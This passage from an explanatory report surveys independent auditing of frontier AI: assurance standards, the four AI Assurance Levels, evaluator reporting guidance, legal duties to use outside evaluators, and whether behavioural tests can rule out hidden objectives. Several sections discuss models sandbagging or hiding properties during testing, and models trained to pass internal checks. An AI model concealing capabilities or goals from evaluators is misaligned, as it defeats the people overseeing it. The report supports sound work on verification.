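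The certificate may still help an auditor, since a company with good record-keeping is less likely to lose the logs of a failed test. But an auditor who gives reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000 and expects to rely on the company's internal controls must still test whether they work.

Laboratory accreditation is closer to what a capability audit needs, because it concerns the quality of test results. But a laboratory can run a test flawlessly even if the test lacks construct validity. NIST's outline distinguishes *verification*, which checks a system against its specification, from *validation*, which checks that it meets the needs of a particular use. A laboratory can often verify a system without knowing the customer, but it can't validate one that way.

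NIST intends to submit its draft to the ISO/IEC process through a US committee. The planned standard would provide a general framework and leave out detailed test methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly to standardise them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

None of these standards specifies how much access or time an auditor of an advanced AI developer needs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to fill this gap. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

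| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; safety documents | Repeating some of the developer's tests; extensive red-teaming; looking for sandbagging; checking that the tested model is the deployed one |
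| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; research on model internals; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company; inspections at short notice | Hardware attestation; several independent audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers |

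They also list what each level can detect and give a sample conclusion, which the next table paraphrases.

| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect | Sample conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; secret models; deliberate concealment | Three weeks of tests through the API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
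| AAL-2 | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its own release rules |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | The auditors can see all major training runs, and computing records rule out hidden ones above an agreed size |
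| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities |

Only the AAL-1 conclusion is directly about what a model can do. The higher levels mainly reduce how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company, so their sample conclusions concern test procedures, release rules and training runs. An honest developer that tests with poor prompts could pass an AAL-3 audit of its conduct and still underestimate its model. The extra time and access at higher levels should help auditors elicit the model's abilities better, but a higher level doesn't by itself add certainty to a finding that the model lacks an ability.

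The AAL-1 example would also need more precise criteria before an accountant could sign it, since "reliably" and "novel" leave a lot of room for disagreement. Its negative wording resembles that of limited assurance under ISAE 3000, and AAL-1 is also called limited assurance. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

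The AAL rules on independence become stricter at each level. AAL-1 auditors make ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, they also need several sources of income, published terms of engagement, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body can inspect the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They leave open which levels the law should eventually require.

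### How the forecasts have held up

The proposal forecast when each level would be feasible. AAL-1 was already possible. AAL-2 would be ready in early to mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. If large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though the proposal described both dates as uncertain.

The first forecast was unlikely to be wrong, because Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies were already using.

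The record on AAL-2 is mixed. METR lists projects in which it red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, so outsiders can now examine some of what happens inside these companies. But these projects concerned monitoring, and there seems to be no public example of an audit that combined all the main parts of AAL-2, such as repeating the developer's capability tests, interviewing staff across the company and confirming the identity of the deployed model. Because the forecast was about feasibility, the lack of a public example leaves it unconfirmed rather than disproved.

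The AAL-3 date, only weeks away, looks optimistic. White-box access to all of a company's models would probably require ways to protect them, and as of January the secure enclaves Anthropic and AISI had tried had run only small models not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues themselves described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

### What evaluators should report

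Guidance on reporting has advanced faster than full audits. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice*, which covers tests scored by software. A companion post, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers evaluations more generally. The table compares both with what ISAE 3000 requires in an assurance report.

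| Item | International network | Canadian institute | ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was measured | The ability, its definition and any parts left out | The purpose and the kind of use it applies to | The subject and the criteria |
| Set-up | Model version, provider, settings, safeguards and version of the test code | Model version, settings and prompts | A summary of the work |
| Elicitation | Each change tried, the reason and the effect | No separate item | No separate item |
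| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | Confidence intervals and limits on interpretation | Significant limitations of the measurement |
| Conflicts of interest | Not covered | The evaluator's relationship with the developer | A statement that the auditor meets independence rules |
| Signed conclusion and level of assurance | Not covered | Not covered | Required |

The two kinds of guidance complement each other. Evaluators who follow the network's advice will produce tests that others can check, but the document explicitly excludes interpretation of results, agent tasks, red-teaming and trials with people. The last three include most of the tests that matter for cyberattacks. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant will sign a carefully worded conclusion, but the standard has no specific guidance on token budgets or refusals.

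The network's most useful rule is that evaluators should not tune prompts and settings on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. Holding questions back prevents tuning from inflating the final score but makes that score less precise. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. If the evaluator saves only 25 questions for the final test and the model gets 21 right, the interval widens to about 65 to 94 per cent. Evaluators with few questions should probably write more before they start tuning.

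The Canadian institute also advises evaluators to withhold some details from the public, such as working jailbreaks and dangerous questions, and to share them with governments or the developer where appropriate. The public report should still describe how the evaluators built and checked the withheld material, so that readers can tell whether the secrecy is justified or is hiding a poor test.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, its draft voluntary guidance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the guidance's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance therefore covers more of the steps between a score and a conclusion than the network's document, which still cited the draft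 in July. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text.

At its public launch, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of research groups and companies that evaluate AI, planned to release its own standard for independent evaluations.

Outsiders can also use reporting standards to check developers' documents. *STREAM*, for example, sets out what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a checklist can reveal that a developer left something out, but not whether the reported results are true.

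### When developers must use outside evaluators

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a general duty to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign it must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models, as well as testing the models themselves. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

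This duty requires the developer to obtain evaluations, but not a signed opinion on its Model Report. Fortune notes that some people think the AI Act and the code imply a need for independent auditors. Requiring them would be a sensible next step, but outside evaluators could meet the code's current terms by testing the model without checking anything the developer has written.

California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it used none. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) confirms that the law does not require independent audits, although the school's earlier analysis shows that the August 2025 version of the bill still had a section on them. *Trust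 but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify it, and concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for such evaluations.

California has since begun building that capacity. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Albergotti (2026) objects in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws of this kind become outdated almost immediately. This objection is stronger against fixed test methods than against rules on independence, which change much more slowly.

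Most outside testing is still at the developer's discretion. The Frontier Model Forum recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's findings, add independence or supply missing expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three kinds: independent evaluations, reviews of the company's own methods, and specialists who try the model on real tasks from their field. All three can produce useful evidence, but none necessarily ends with a signed conclusion.

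### Whether the law asks for more than tests can show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the kind of evidence audits produce is a deeper problem than the shortage of audits. They say new AI laws and policies presuppose evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and has only limited catastrophic capability. Evaluators mostly supply behavioural tests, but a model that hides a property during testing can leave the same record as one that never had it, so a clean record can't show that the property is absent.

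A safety claim is *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. The *audit gap* is the difference between the access implicit in the evidence a law accepts and the access that independent evaluators can usually get.

To show how common the gap is, they color-coded 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks. Green means evaluators can routinely check the claims, amber means they could do so partly or with better access arrangements, and red means they would need access that nobody currently provides at scale.

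| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green in part | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | 16 | The EU's rules for systemic-risk models and its code of practice; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Red | 3 | The EU's rules for high-risk systems; California's SB 53; SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed |
| Not rated | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

Singapore did best because its testing programme sticks to claims that behavioural tests can support, such as robustness to specified inputs.

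The inventory is not fully reliable. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. One of the four was SB 53, which they say has no civil penalties, although the enacted law allows up to $1 million per violation. Their text refers to four red entries but the table has three, apparently because the text counts SB 1047 twice. They also count a United Arab Emirates strategy as a new instrument since 2019, but their reference list dates it to 2017.

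Seth and Sankarapu's colour ratings also don't follow from their definition. They record that SB 53 accepts behavioural tests and documents as evidence, which evaluators can often examine. They rate it red because they read the law as requiring claims about hidden objectives that such evidence can't support. But SB 53 requires developers to describe and summarise their risk assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. The EU's code, rated amber, is a better example of the problem because it requires developers to justify a conclusion that the risks are acceptable. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding involves judgement and that reasonable people could disagree about borderline entries.

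Their central argument doesn't depend on the inventory, but it does depend on how well a model can hide. Suppose the chance that a model has a hidden property is $q$ before testing, the tests would expose it with probability $c$, and they never accuse an innocent model. After a clean result, the chance is

$$\frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}$$

If $q$ is 10 per cent and the model hides perfectly, so that $c$ is zero, a clean result leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If the tests would expose half of such models, the chance falls to 5.3 per cent, and if they would expose nine in ten, it falls to 1.1 per cent. Behavioural tests can therefore give some evidence of absence, but only if someone has a good estimate of $c$. Blind audit experiments estimate $c$ only for planted properties.

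The same formula applies to probes and other internal methods, which have no special exemption from missing things. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose a trial in which a developer supports a narrow claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a linear probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new examples;
- a patching experiment that identifies which parts of the model produce the behaviour;
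- a comparison showing that the behaviour's internal signature appeared during safety training.

An independent evaluator would repeat the tests behind all three kinds of evidence in a secure enclave, with a fixed computing budget, and publish the result even if the evidence failed to reproduce. Proponents think probes and smaller-scale patching are practical now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks is not yet feasible for models with more than 405 billion. Requiring the three kinds of evidence to agree is a reasonable safeguard, since each can mislead on its own. However, all three could share a blind spot, and developers might train models to pass the checks.

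One worked example is a claim about propensity: that a model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. A successful trial would show something about why the model refuses, but not that it lacks the knowledge, and someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing.

For capabilities, Seth and Sankarapu accept much of current practice. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a capability is present, and often adequate for narrow bounds on what a model can do. They object to broad claims that a catastrophic capability is absent. An auditor can test such a claim by training the model further to see whether the capability appears, as the blue team did in the UK sandbagging exercise, an option that doesn't exist for hidden objectives. This is still behavioural evidence, but it requires deeper access to the model.

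Two of the paper's recommendations would be useful even if the trial failed. Laws should state what behavioural tests can and cannot establish, and should set different standards of evidence for bounded capabilities and for hidden properties. If internal evidence is found to be unreliable, the paper recommends that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support, which seems better than accepting a weaker kind of proof and calling it by the same name.

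### Who pays, who controls access and who acts on the findings

An auditor can follow every standard and still depend financially on the company it audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that charitable donations have helped pay for independent assessments, but are too small and unpredictable to support the number now needed. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help start. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withdrawing its business. But the industry would still supply the money, so the fund would need managers whom the developers can't dismiss.

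Developers also control evaluators' access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A published evaluation may therefore be accurate but misleading if the developer chose which models the evaluators saw or which results they could release.

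Brundage and colleagues suggest remedies from other industries. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

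Even a well-run evaluation achieves little if nobody responds to it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific, proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or model change, that explicitly credited the finding.

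They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

These figures probably understate how often companies act. A developer may fix a problem quietly, or announce a new safeguard without mentioning who prompted it, and both would count as no response in the study. Companies may have good reason not to disclose a flaw that attackers could still exploit. But a buyer or regulator who reads about a serious finding usually can't tell whether the developer has dealt with it, and the evaluator often has no formal right to find out. Casper, Singh and colleagues compared these arrangements with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures that would require a company to respond and let someone else verify the repair.
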